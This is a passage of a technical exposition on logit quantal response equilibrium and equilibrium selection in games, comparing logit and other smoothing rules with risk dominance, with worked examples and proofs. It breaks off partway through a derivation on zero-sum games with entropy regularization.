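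Tests of the method used 20 randomly generated games of each size. For games with three players, at most five moves in a row and two actions per information set, the normal-form program took a median of 340 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for two sequence-form programs. The normal-form program solved none of the larger games within the limits on time and iterations. The sequence-form programs solved most four-player games with up to 50 moves, in median times of about 10 and 12 minutes. But when the three-player games had up to eight moves, one sequence-form program failed in 45% of the runs and the other in 95%, although both follow the same path in theory.

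### Games that continue from state to state

In a stochastic game, the players' actions determine both their current payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. The game may go on forever, with future payoffs discounted by a factor δ below 1 per period. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a profile of Markov strategies in which no player can gain by deviating in any state.

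In a logit Markov quantal response equilibrium, players use the logit response in every state. The payoff of an action includes its consequences for later periods:

Qᵢ(s, a) = expected payoff now + δ × expected value of the next state to player i.

The value of a state is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the player's own choice probabilities. Choice probabilities and values therefore depend on each other, and the analyst has to solve for both together. If an action raises the chance of reaching a state by ten percentage points, and that state is worth 100 more than the alternative, the action's payoff rises by 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 at δ = 0.9. This gain grows with δ, so at the same λ, players who care more about the future are less likely to make the mistake of passing up the action.

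Such an equilibrium exists in every finite discounted stochastic game, and its limits as λ goes to infinity are Markov perfect equilibria. At λ = 0, play is uniform in every state, and the values can be found by solving linear equations. The principal branch starts at this point and leads to the Markov perfect equilibrium that the method selects.

If the running game repeats forever and has only one state, the players' current actions don't affect their future payoffs, so the logit equations are the same as in the single game. For any δ, the branch leads to both players choosing Y in every period. The players could share the gains more evenly by alternating between X and Y, but a Markov strategy cannot do this unless the state records whose turn it is. Even then, the branch leads to Y in both states, because neither action affects what comes next.

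## Logit selection compared with risk dominance in two-by-two games

The principal branch of the running game ends at Y, although X is the risk-dominant equilibrium. This contradicts a theorem Turocy published in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, which states that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games for any response function that satisfies a monotonicity condition. Zhang and Hofbauer showed that this claim fails in general, although it holds in symmetric coordination games. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, still cites the original claim for all two-by-two coordination games with two strict equilibria, but applies it only to symmetric ones.

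### Three numbers that determine the selection

In a two-by-two coordination game, each player loses one amount by deviating alone at X and another by deviating alone at Y. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sums of these two losses for players 1 and 2. In the running game, s₁ = 20 + 60 = 80 and s₂ = 19 + 1 = 20. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 play X in the mixed equilibrium, and let c = s₂/s₁ be the ratio of the payoff scales. The running game has p = 0.05, q = 0.75 and c = 0.25.

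X is worth s₁(y − q) more than Y to player 1 and s₂(x − p) more to player 2. With κ = λs₁, the logit equations become

x = 1/(1 + exp(−κ(y − q)))

y = 1/(1 + exp(−κc(x − p))).

The end of the path therefore depends only on p, q and c, whereas risk dominance does not depend on c. The product of the losses is s₁s₂(1 − p)(1 − q) at X and s₁s₂pq at Y, so X is risk-dominant exactly when p + q < 1.

### When the path must end at the risk-dominant equilibrium

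Suppose that c = 1 and p + q < 1. To prove that the path ends at X, Zhang uses the line x + y = 1, which passes through uniform play. Two logit probabilities add up to one only if the corresponding payoff advantages add up to zero. A logit equilibrium on the line at a positive κ would therefore need (y − q) + (x − p) = 0, or x + y = p + q. But p + q is below 1, so the path cannot return to the line after it leaves uniform play.

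It remains to find the side on which the path starts. For small κ,

x ≈ 1/2 + κ(1/2 − q)/4

y ≈ 1/2 + κ(1/2 − p)/4,

so x + y is about 1 + κ(1 − p − q)/4, which is above 1. The path stays on that side, where X is the only Nash equilibrium, since x + y is zero at Y and p + q at the mixed equilibrium. If p + q > 1, the same argument leads to Y.

For other values of c, the advantages add up to zero when (y − q) + c(x − p) = 0. This condition meets the line x + y = 1 at exactly one point, where x = (1 − q − cp)/(1 − c). The path might cross there, but only if a positive κ makes the point a logit equilibrium. Such a κ exists only if the path's initial direction disagrees with risk dominance, that is, if 1 − p − q and (1 + c)/2 − cp − q have opposite signs. Zhang's theorem follows:

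- The path ends at X if p + q < 1 and cp + q < (1 + c)/2.
- The path ends at Y if p + q > 1 and cp + q > (1 + c)/2.

The second inequality in each line compares the sums of the two players' deviation losses, whereas risk dominance compares the products. The path starts towards the equilibrium with the larger sum, and it ends there if that equilibrium also has the larger product.

In the running game the two criteria disagree. The product is larger for X (380 against 60), and the sum is larger for Y (61 against 39). The theorem does not cover this case. The only possible crossing point is x ≈ 32% and y ≈ 68%, which is a logit equilibrium at λ ≈ 0.144. It lies on the other curve of logit equilibria, because on the principal branch player 1 plays X less than 6% of the time at that λ. The principal branch therefore never crosses the line and ends at Y.

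### The error in the earlier proof

Zhang traces Turocy's mistake to the proof of Theorem 7 in the 2005 paper, which uses a stronger condition than risk dominance. The proof assumes that the same action is each player's best reply to an opponent who plays both actions equally often. For X this means that p and q are both below 1/2, whereas risk dominance requires only that they add up to less than 1.

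Under the stronger condition, the conclusion holds for every c. The path first moves into the region where both players choose X more than half the time. To leave, it would have to reach a point where one player chooses X exactly half the time and the other at least half the time. But X would then be strictly better for the first player, who would choose it more than half the time.

Symmetric coordination games have p = q, so they meet the condition for one of the actions unless there is an exact tie. The running game does not meet it for either action, because against an opponent who mixes evenly, player 1's best reply is Y and player 2's is X.

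### The running game with player 2's payoffs multiplied by four

Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by four gives player 2 a payoff of 76 from a match on X and 4 from a match on Y. Like any such rescaling, this leaves the best replies, the Nash equilibria and the risk-dominant equilibrium unchanged. But c rises from 0.25 to 1, and the principal branch ends at X.

Each pair in the table gives the two players' probabilities of X on the principal branch.

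| λ | Original payoffs | Player 2's payoffs times 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (50%, 50%) | (50%, 50%) |
| 0.05 | (33%, 57%) | (66%, 92%) |
| 0.1 | (19%, 57%) | (88%, 100%) |
| 0.15 | (5%, 50%) | (95%, 100%) |
| 0.5 | (0%, 38%) | (100%, 100%) |
| Limit | (0%, 0%) | (100%, 100%) |

With the original payoffs, player 2 prefers X at low λ but has too little at stake to choose it reliably. Player 2's probability of X peaks at about 58%, short of the 75% needed for player 1 to prefer X. Player 1 moves towards Y as λ rises, and once player 1 plays X less than 5% of the time, player 2 prefers Y too. With the larger payoffs, player 2's probability of X reaches 75% at a λ of about 0.03, while player 1 is still mixing almost evenly. Both players prefer X at every higher λ.

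When one player's payoff scale is much larger than the other's, that player's best reply to uniform play determines which equilibrium is selected. As c goes to zero, player 2 keeps mixing almost evenly while player 1 settles on a best reply, so the path ends at X if q < 1/2 and at Y if q > 1/2, regardless of p. As c grows without limit, the endpoint depends only on p, in the same way.

### Where the selection switches

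Somewhere between c = 0.25 and c = 1, the selection in the running game switches from Y to X. At the switching value, the principal branch runs into the other curve of logit equilibria, which makes it possible to calculate that value. Let L(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). Eliminating κ from the two logit equations gives

(y − q)L(y) = c(x − p)L(x).

The curves can meet only where the derivatives of both sides are zero, which gives

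p = x + x(1 − x)L(x)

q = y + y(1 − y)L(y).

For the running game, the solution is x ≈ 0.254 and y ≈ 0.628. Putting these values into the first equation gives c ≈ 0.291, so the selection switches once player 2's payoffs rise by about 16%. Suppose player 1's payoffs are in dollars, player 2's are in euros, and a euro is worth $1.20. Logit selects Y with the unconverted payoffs but X if the analyst first converts player 2's payoffs to dollars.

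Zhang also derives an approximation that is accurate when p and q are close to 1/2. It places the boundary between the two selections at roughly q − 1/2 = −√c(p − 1/2), and this first-order term is the same for other common forms of noise. For the running game, the approximation puts the switch at c ≈ 0.309, which is slightly too high. It gives the wrong selection in the variant where player 1 gets 56 instead of 60 from a match on Y. In that variant, the principal branch turns back and ends at X.

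Zhang applies these methods to a game with punishment. Player 1 decides whether to give up 1 to contribute to something that benefits player 2. Player 2 decides whether to punish a failure to contribute, which lowers player 2's payoff by 1 and player 1's by the amount of a fine. The only strict equilibrium is for player 1 not to contribute and player 2 not to punish. Logit nevertheless selects an equilibrium in which player 1 contributes if the fine is 5, but not if it is 4. When the fine is 5, player 1 has much more at stake than player 2 and learns to contribute while player 2 still punishes fairly often. Player 2 then rarely faces a failure to contribute, and in the limit would still punish one half the time.

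This result also depends on the payoff scales, so it does not by itself explain how punishment sustains cooperation. With the fine of 5, c is 0.2, below the switching value of about 0.33. Doubling player 2's payoffs raises c to 0.4, and the path then ends without contributions.

With more than two actions, symmetry no longer guarantees a close link to risk dominance. In one of Zhang's symmetric three-action games, the first action satisfies a natural extension of risk dominance, since it is a best reply whenever the opponent plays it at least half the time. The third action is the best reply to uniform play, but the principal branch leads to the second action. In *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, Dong and Zhang (2026) found a selection rule for the logarithmic regularizer in games with many actions where players earn something only if they all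 choose the same one. They list the corresponding problem for logit as open, but a condition from Zhang's earlier work settles one case by ensuring that logit selects an outcome if every player prefers it to all other outcomes where their actions match.

### Selections that hold for every symmetric response function

Friedman and Mauersberger arrived at essentially the same conditions as Zhang and Hofbauer without following a particular path. They take the set of all QRE that satisfy their symmetry axioms and determine which Nash equilibria this set connects to uniform play. If there is only one, and logit selects an equilibrium, it must select that one, because logit equilibria belong to the set. The table restates their result in terms of p, q and c, leaving out exact ties, with the actions labelled so that q < 1/2.

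| Condition on p | Condition on c | Selected equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| p < 1/2 | None | X |
| 1/2 < p < 1 − q | c ≤ (1/2 − q)/(p − 1/2) | X |
| p > 1 − q | c ≥ (1/2 − q)/(p − 1/2) | Y |

Applying the table to the running game requires swapping the names of X and Y, which gives p = 0.95 and q = 0.25. The last row then applies if c is at least 5/9, and the selected equilibrium is the one originally called X. Player 2's payoffs would have to be about 2.2 times as large for c to reach 5/9. With the original payoffs, no row applies, and the set connects uniform play to all three Nash equilibria.

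The connection to X passes through a single point, the same point where Zhang's path could cross the line x + y = 1. At that point, each player would lose 5.33 by choosing the worse action and chooses the better one 68% of the time. The response function determines whether a path passes through this point. The logit path misses it, while the logarithmic regularizer's path leads to X.

In every case in the table, the selected equilibrium is risk-dominant. Logit selection can therefore differ from risk dominance only in games where the symmetry axioms do not determine the selection. This makes the logit selection of Y in the running game less convincing, because it depends on the exact shape of the response function as well as on the payoff scales.

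### What a common precision compares

In standard utility theory, payoffs represent a player's preferences over lotteries, and their zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by four therefore does not change player 2's preferences. This rescaling also leaves the Nash equilibria and the risk-dominant equilibrium unchanged, but it can change the limiting logit equilibrium. Two analysts who agree about both players' preferences can therefore select different equilibria if they measure payoffs in different units.

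The dependence comes from using the same λ for both players. A logit player chooses the better of two actions about 73% of the time when the payoff difference is 1/λ. A common λ therefore assumes that a payoff difference of one unit reduces mistakes equally for both players, an assumption that their preferences alone cannot justify. If each player has a separate precision, multiplying player 2's payoffs by four has the same effect as multiplying player 2's precision by four. In the running game, logit selects Y if the players are equally precise and X if player 2 is 20% more precise.

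### Payoffs in money

One defence is that payoffs in experiments are amounts of money, which do have a common unit. *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) gives logit a foundation of this kind. Suppose two players play two unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs. If they may treat the games separately, the probability of a pair of actions, one in each game, is the product of the two actions' probabilities. Exponential weights fit this pattern because they turn sums of payoffs into products. If players may treat games separately and never choose a worse action more often than a better one, the only solution concepts left are Nash equilibrium, logit equilibrium and some of their refinements.

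Adding payoffs across games requires each player's payoffs to be in the same unit in every game. It does not require comparing payoffs between players, since no sum mixes two players' payoffs. Players with different logit precisions satisfy both assumptions. A separate axiom, anonymity, rules out different precisions by requiring that swapping the players' names also swaps the predictions. Sandomirskiy and colleagues describe anonymity as a simplifying assumption, but equilibrium selection depends heavily on it.

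Anonymity is a reasonable assumption in a laboratory experiment with random roles and a common currency. It is harder to defend for a large firm and one of its customers, because a dollar may matter much more to one than to the other.

Even in the laboratory, using money as the payoff assumes that players are risk neutral. Suppose instead that both players value an amount of money at its square root. The deviation losses in the running game are then 4.47 and 4.36 at X, and 7.75 and 1 at Y. X now has the larger sum, 8.83 to 8.75, as well as the larger product, so this moderate risk aversion changes the logit selection from Y to X.

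### Precision as a measured trait

Another defence treats λ as a trait that researchers can estimate for each player from other games. The ratio of the players' precisions would then be a fact about them. Changing the payoff units would not affect which equilibrium is selected, because the estimated precisions would change in inverse proportion.

This works only if the trait is stable, and there is evidence against that. Zhang notes that estimates of λ usually rise as subjects gain experience and can differ considerably between experiments. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2023) sees no reason to expect the same precision in different games, since some are easier to learn than others. Compte also points out that a fixed λ cannot explain the data in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), where behaviour was not sensitive to the scale of the payoffs.

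Compte instead derives the precision from the game, raising it from zero as long as repeated logit replies remain stable. Rescaling all payoffs then has no effect on predicted behaviour, but rescaling one player's payoffs still can. The effect may be small. In a game where two players decide when to stop sharing a growing prize, halving player 2's payoffs left both players' average stopping times at about 52. But that game has a unique equilibrium outcome, so a small change in behaviour cannot move the players from one equilibrium to another.

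Even a stable estimate of the players' precisions would not be enough to predict selection, because selection depends on the whole path from λ = 0 to infinity, while an estimate describes players at one stage of their experience. If player 2 learns faster at first and player 1 catches up later, the ratio of their precisions changes along the path, which may change the equilibrium they reach.

### Normalizing the payoffs first

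The analyst could also rescale each player's payoffs by a fixed rule before applying a common λ, such as dividing them by the difference between that player's highest and lowest payoffs. In the running game, player 1's payoffs are divided by 60 and player 2's by 19, which raises c to about 0.79. Logit then selects X, and multiplying player 2's payoffs by four no longer affects the selection.

But this rule makes the selection depend on payoffs that should be irrelevant. Suppose player 2 receives a bonus of 100 whenever player 1 plays Y. The bonus would not affect logit choices without normalization, but it makes player 2's payoffs range from 0 to 101, so the rule divides them by 101 instead of 19. This lowers c to about 0.15, and logit selects Y.

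Dividing each player's payoffs by the sum of that player's two deviation losses avoids this problem, since the bonus does not affect those losses. It also sets c to 1 in every two-by-two coordination game. By Zhang's theorem, logit then always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, as Turocy claimed, but comparing p + q with 1 directly selects the same equilibrium. This normalization also removes the differences in stakes that motivated the logit model. A player who can lose a few cents becomes as careful as one who can lose thousands of dollars if their payoffs are proportional.

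## How the choice of regularizer changes the selected equilibrium

In the running game, logit smoothing leads to Y, while the logarithmic regularizer leads to X. Both paths start at uniform play and use the same payoffs, so the difference must come from the smoothing term. Because this game's equilibria are isolated, the regularizer can affect the selection only by changing the path from uniform play. When the equilibria form a convex set, the regularizer has a direct effect. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) shows that, for one class of coordination games, choosing the regularizer amounts to choosing which equilibrium the smoothed equilibrium lies near.

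### A boundary for any symmetric noise

With two actions, X and Y, a response function gives the probability of X as σ(λd), where d is how much more X is worth than Y. Zhang derives the boundary between the two selections for any σ that both players share, provided it is the cumulative distribution function of a symmetric distribution with a single peak at zero.

Let f be the inverse of σ. A player then chooses X with probability x when λ times the payoff advantage of X equals f(x). For logit, f is the function L(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). As before, p and q are the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 play X in the mixed equilibrium, and c is the ratio of player 2's payoff scale to player 1's. Eliminating λ from the two players' conditions, as for logit, gives

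(y − q)f(y) = c(x − p)f(x).

For almost all values of p, q and c, the path from uniform play ends at one of the pure equilibria. As with logit, the selection switches when this path touches the other curve of solutions. The derivatives of both sides are zero at that point, so

p = x + f(x)/f′(x)

q = y + f(y)/f′(y).

These equations make x − p equal to −f(x)/f′(x) and y − q equal to −f(y)/f′(y). Substituting both into the equation for the curves gives

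f(y)²/f′(y) = c f(x)²/f′(x).

Each p corresponds to exactly one x, because x + f(x)/f′(x) increases with x. Let H(p) be the value of f(x)/√f′(x) at that x. It is negative when p is below 1/2 and positive when p is above 1/2. On the boundary, p and q must lie on opposite sides of 1/2, since otherwise both players have the same best reply to uniform play and the path leads there whatever the noise. The boundary is therefore

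H(q) = −√c H(p).

Close to 1/2, f is almost a straight line through zero with some slope a. Then f(x)/f′(x) is about x − 1/2, so p − 1/2 is about twice x − 1/2, and H(p) is about √a(p − 1/2)/2. The factor √a/2 appears on both sides of the boundary equation and cancels, which leaves

q − 1/2 ≈ −√c(p − 1/2).

Near a tie, two noise distributions differ only in the slope a. Changing a is equivalent to changing λ for both players, so it only affects how quickly they move along the path.

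### Seven kinds of smoothing in the running game

Zhang compared six kinds of smoothing at c = 0.25, the value in the running game. Five come from payoff noise with an extreme-value, normal, Cauchy, exponential or uniform distribution, and the sixth is the logarithmic regularizer. The straight line approximated all six boundaries well, and Zhang concluded that the selection depends largely on the payoffs and little on the noise.

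The table applies the exact formula to the running game, where p = 0.05 and q = 0.75. It also includes the quadratic regularizer, for which f is a straight line and the approximation is exact. The path leads to X if q is below the boundary and to Y if q is above it. The last column gives the value of c above which the path leads to X, with p and q held fixed.

| Smoothing | Boundary value of q at c = 0.25 | Selected equilibrium | Value of c at the switch |
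|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic regularizer | 0.725 | Y | 0.309 |
| Normal noise (probit) | 0.730 | Y | 0.295 |
| Extreme-value noise (logit) | 0.732 | Y | 0.291 |
| Uniform noise | 0.734 | Y | 0.286 |
| Exponential noise | 0.746 | Y | 0.259 |
| Cauchy noise | 0.749 | Y | 0.252 |
| Logarithmic regularizer | 0.756 | X | 0.237 |

The boundaries are close together, but the running game lies between the last two. With Cauchy noise, raising player 2's payoffs by less than 1% would change the selection to X.

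The order of the rows reflects how persistent costly mistakes are. If the noise has a smooth density, f(x) is approximately a[(x − 1/2) + β(x − 1/2)³] for some constant β, and the next term of the boundary is

q − 1/2 ≈ −√c(p − 1/2) − (β/8)√c(1 − c)(p − 1/2)³.

The constant β is 0 for the quadratic regularizer, 4/3 for logit and 4 for the logarithmic regularizer. A large β means that mistakes become rare only when the payoff difference is very large. If a logit player and a logarithmic player are equally sensitive to small payoff differences, the logarithmic player needs a payoff difference about 3.2 times as large to choose the better action 95% of the time. For exponential and uniform noise, the density of the difference between two disturbances has a corner at zero, so the correction starts with a squared term instead.

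The correction disappears at c = 1. The boundary is then exactly p + q = 1 for every σ in this class, so all of these rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

For other values of c, the rules differ mainly when one player almost always chooses one action in the mixed equilibrium. At c = 0.25, the logit and logarithmic boundaries differ by about 0.004 when p is 0.2, by 0.024 when p is 0.05, and by 0.07 as p approaches zero. The two rules select different equilibria for less than 1% of all pairs (p, q).

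In the running game, Friedman and Mauersberger's symmetry axioms do not guarantee that X is selected unless c is at least 5/9, whereas all seven rules in the table already select X at c = 0.31. The axioms also allow response functions with much less regular shapes than these seven.

### The square-root rule

Zhang and Hofbauer showed that, with the logarithmic regularizer, the path leads to the pure equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the two players' deviation losses. In the running game, this sum is √20 + √19 ≈ 8.83 for X and √60 + √1 ≈ 8.75 for Y.

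Squaring the sum for losses a and b gives

(√a + √b)² = a + b + 2√(ab).

The rule therefore adds the sum of the losses, which determines the initial direction of the path, to twice the square root of their product, which determines risk dominance. This gives 39 + 39.0 = 78.0 for X and 61 + 15.5 = 76.5 for Y. The rule favours X because X's advantage in the product term is slightly larger than Y's advantage in the sum. When the sum and the product favour the same equilibrium, the square-root rule favours it too.

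The logarithmic selection still depends on the payoff scales. If player 2's payoffs fell by slightly more than 5%, the rule would select Y.

The two paths diverge because player 1 mistakenly plays X at different rates. On the logit path, player 1's probability of X falls below 5%, and player 2 then turns to Y. On the logarithmic path, player 1 keeps playing X despite the loss in payoff, so the probability of X never falls below about 25%. Player 2 therefore continues to move towards X until player 1 prefers X as well.

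Zhang suggests using the square-root rule as a quick estimate for other kinds of smoothing, since it needs only the payoffs, not a numerical path. The estimate works well unless the two sums are close, as they are in the running game, where they differ by about 1%.

Programs that compute equilibria use both kinds of smoothing. Hou and colleagues follow a path based on entropy, while *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026) adds logarithmic barrier terms to the payoffs. Both paths end at a Nash equilibrium, but in a game with several equilibria they can end at different ones, even if they start from the same strategies.

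### More than two actions

Dong and Zhang extended the square-root rule to two-player games with any number of actions, provided the players earn nothing unless they choose the same action. Their method also covers games with more players, but the rule then takes a different form.

Let aᵢⱼ > 0 be player i's payoff if everyone chooses action j, and let xᵢⱼ be the probability that player i chooses it. Each player maximizes λ times the expected payoff plus the sum of the logarithms of the player's own probabilities. Let Pⱼ be the probability that all players choose j, and let Uⱼ = λPⱼ. Multiplying the first-order condition for xᵢⱼ by xᵢⱼ gives

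μᵢxᵢⱼ = 1 + aᵢⱼUⱼ,

where μᵢ is the multiplier that makes player i's probabilities add up to one. The product of the xᵢⱼ over all n players is Pⱼ, which equals Uⱼ/λ. Multiplying the equations for all players and rearranging therefore gives

Uⱼ / [(1 + a₁ⱼUⱼ) × … × (1 + aₙⱼUⱼ)] = λ/(μ₁ × … × μₙ).

The right-hand side, which Dong and Zhang call h, is the same for every action. The equilibrium conditions therefore become one equation per action, connected only through h.

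As Uⱼ grows from zero, the left-hand side rises to a single peak and then falls back towards zero. The height of the peak, Mⱼ, is the payoff index of action j. For any positive h below Mⱼ, the equation has two solutions for Uⱼ, one on each side of the peak.

At uniform play, λ, h and every Uⱼ are zero, so all the actions start on their rising sides. Then h increases until it reaches the lowest peak, which belongs to some action k. It can't go higher, because the equation for k would have no solution, so the path crosses the peak and continues down the falling side for k. As h declines, the other actions go back down their rising sides, since h never reached their peaks. Eventually Uₖ grows without limit while the other Uⱼ go to zero, and every player chooses k. The path therefore selects the action with the smallest index, if only one action has it.

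In the running example, the index is about 0.01282 for X and 0.01307 for Y, so the path crosses the peak for X. The table shows this path.

| U for X | U for Y | h | λ | Player 1's probability of X | Player 2's probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.0104 | 0.10 | 34% | 57% |
| 0.051 (peak) | 0.083 | 0.0128 | 0.32 | 25% | 65% |
| 0.110 | 0.038 | 0.0111 | 0.30 | 50% | 75% |
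| 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.0024 | 1.11 | 95% | 95% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | No limit | 100% | 100% |

Along this path, λ falls from about 0.324 to 0.296 before rising again. This does not affect the proof, because Dong and Zhang measure progress by Uₖ rather than λ, and Uₖ increases along the whole path.

With two players who earn a and b from matching on an action, 1/M is the smallest value of

(1 + at)(1 + bt)/t = 1/t + a + b + abt

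over all positive t. The minimum is at t = 1/√(ab), where the expression equals (√a + √b)². The action with the smallest index is therefore the one with the largest sum of square roots, however many actions there are.

Suppose the running game had a third action, Z, with payoffs of (30, 12) if both players chose it and nothing if only one did. Matching on X would still have the largest product of payoffs, 380 against 360 for Z, and matching on Y would have the largest sum, 61 against 42 for Z. But the logarithmic path would lead to Z, because matching on Z would have the largest sum of the square roots of the payoffs, √30 + √12, or about 8.94.

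### Three players

The index still determines the selection when there are three players, but the sum of square roots does not. In Dong and Zhang's counterexample, the three players get 16, 1 and 1 if they all choose A, and 4.41 each if they all choose B. The square roots add up to 6 for A and 6.3 for B, so the square-root rule would select B. The two values of 1/M are the minima over positive t of

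A: 1/t + 18 + 33t + 16t²

B: 1/t + 13.23 + 58.34t + 85.77t².

These minima are about 29.94 for A and 29.77 for B, so A has the smaller index and the path leads to A. The terms after 1/t contain the sum of the three payoffs, the sum of their pairwise products, and the product of all three. With only two players, there is no separate term for pairs, and the minimum simplifies to a square.

The method requires that players earn nothing when their choices differ. The analyst can put any two-by-two coordination game in this form, because adding a bonus that depends only on the opponent's action does not change a player's choices. The mismatch payoffs become zero, and the deviation losses become the payoffs from matching. With three or more actions, a player's payoffs can differ across mismatches in ways that no such bonus can remove, and Dong and Zhang's index then does not apply.

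### When every response function selects the same equilibrium

Zhang found a condition under which the form of the smoothing does not affect which equilibrium is selected in symmetric two-player games. The result holds for all continuous, monotonic and cumulative response functions, as long as both players use the same one. These functions include Luce's power rule for positive payoffs, which comes from neither additive noise nor a regularizer.

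Zhang says that action i pairwise payoff dominates action j if i has a higher expected payoff than j whenever the opponent mixes evenly over a set of actions that contains both. An action that pairwise payoff dominates every other action is globally pairwise payoff dominant. If both players choosing this action is a Nash equilibrium, the path of symmetric smoothed equilibria leads to that equilibrium.

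The set of all actions is one of the sets in the definition, so the dominant action is the best reply to uniform play. Monotonicity then makes it the most common action at the start of the path. To lose this position, it would have to tie with some other action j, with no third action more common than these two.

Any such mixture is an average of even mixtures over sets that contain both actions. For example, playing A 40%, B 40% and C 20% of the time is the same as mixing evenly over all three actions with probability 60% and over A and B with probability 40%. The dominant action has a higher payoff than j against each of these even mixtures, and therefore against their average. By monotonicity it must then be more common than j, which contradicts the tie. The dominant action therefore remains the most common along the whole path. The only Nash equilibrium in which it is the most common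 action is the one where both players always choose it, so the path must end there.

### A game in which logit ignores half-dominance

Morris and colleagues introduced a related condition, half-dominance, in 1995. An action is half-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever the opponent plays it at least half the time. In symmetric two-by-two coordination games, this is the same as risk dominance. Zhang notes that many other selection methods select a half-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. These include Carlsson and van Damme's method, in which players observe the payoffs with a slight error.

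Smoothing does not always choose it. The table gives a player's own payoffs in Zhang's symmetric game with three actions.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Player plays B | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Player plays C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A is half-dominant. For example, against an opponent who plays A half the time and B the other half, A has an expected payoff of 3, while B and C have 2.5 each. The best reply to uniform play is C, because its row adds up to 9 and each of the other two adds up to 8, but the logit path leads to B.

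| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| 1 | 1% | 78% | 21% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At first C becomes more common, since it is the best reply to uniform play. This hurts A more than B, because A gets only 2 against C while B gets 3. A then becomes rarer, which makes it even less attractive, since A does well only against itself. Once the players choose almost only B and C, B is the better reply if the opponent plays it more than a third of the time. B is already more common than that by then, so it overtakes C.

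The logarithmic regularizer's path also leads to B, so this result is not specific to the logit form. But no action in this game is globally pairwise payoff dominant, so Zhang's theorem does not guarantee that every response function leads to B. If each player received more than 7, instead of 6, when both chose A, then A would meet this condition and every response function covered by the theorem would select it.

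In a coordination game, an action is globally pairwise payoff dominant exactly when it is the only best reply whenever it is the opponent's most common action. Such an action is always half-dominant. In games with three actions, an action is globally pairwise payoff dominant exactly when it is half-dominant and the only best reply to uniform play.

In some symmetric games, the path leads to a strategy that is not half-dominant. In one of Zhang's examples, A gives a payoff of 2 against A, 4 against B and 0 against C. B gives 5 against C and 0 otherwise, and C always gives 0. The path leads to A because A is globally pairwise payoff dominant. But A is not half-dominant, because B is the best reply to an opponent who plays A half the time and C the other half.

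## Zero-sum games with a continuum of equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Unlike the running game, such a game has exactly one smoothed equilibrium at every positive temperature, so there is only one path to follow as the temperature falls to zero. If the original game has many Nash equilibria, this path approaches the one with the smallest penalty.

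### One value, many equilibria

Write xAy for player 1's expected payoff when the players use the mixed strategies x and y. Player 2's payoff is −xAy, so player 2 tries to make xAy small. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both Nash equilibria. Since no player gains by deviating alone,

xAy ≤ xAy′ ≤ x′Ay′ ≤ x′Ay ≤ xAy.

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Every equilibrium therefore gives player 1 the same payoff, the value of the game. The pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y) are also equilibria, so the players can combine strategies from different equilibria.

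A strategy of player 1 is part of an equilibrium exactly when it guarantees player 1 at least the value of the game against every action of player 2. Any weighted average of two such strategies also does, so player 1's equilibrium strategies form a convex set, and so do player 2's.

Almost every two-player zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, as *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) points out, because a continuum requires exact ties between payoffs. But a game's rules can create such ties, as in Kuhn poker, a small version of poker with three cards.

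The table gives player 1's payoffs in a game with three rows.

| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −2 |
| Middle | −1 | 1 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 |

If player 1 plays Top with probability x₁ and Middle with probability x₂, the expected payoff is 2x₁ − x₂ against Left and x₂ − 2x₁ against Right. One of these is negative unless x₂ = 2x₁. The value of the game is zero, so player 1's equilibrium strategies are (p, 2p, 1 − 3p) for 0 ≤ p ≤ 1/3. Player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to play Left with probability 1/2.

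### One smoothed equilibrium at each temperature

With an entropy term, player 1 maximizes xAy + τH(x), where H is Shannon entropy, and player 2 minimizes xAy − τH(y). Since terms that depend only on the opponent's strategy do not affect a player's choice, both players optimize the same function from opposite sides:

f(x, y) = xAy + τH(x) − τH(y).

*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) formulates quantal response equilibrium in this way. The chain of inequalities above also applies to f, so if (x, y) and (x′, y′) were both equilibria of the smoothed game, x and x′ would both be best replies to y. But the entropy term makes the best reply unique, so x = x′, and y = y′ for the same reason. The logit equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore form a single curve that never turns back or splits.

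The table follows this curve in the three-row game.

| τ | Top | Middle | Safe | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 39.3% | 34.4% | 43.3% |
| 0.5 | 23.4% | 42.0% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.1 | 21.9% | 43.5% | 34.6% | 48.9% |
| Limit at 0 | 21.8% | 43.6% | 34.6% | 50.0% |

### Why vanishing entropy selects the most spread-out equilibrium

Let (x_τ, y_τ) be the smoothed equilibrium and (x\*, y\*) any Nash equilibrium of the original game, whose value is v. In the smoothed game, player 1 does not gain by switching to x\*, and player 2 does not gain by switching to y\*:

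x\*Ay_τ + τH(x\*) ≤ x_τAy_τ + τH(x_τ)

x_τAy_τ − τH(y_τ) ≤ x_τAy\* − τH(y\*).

Adding the two lines and cancelling x_τAy_τ gives

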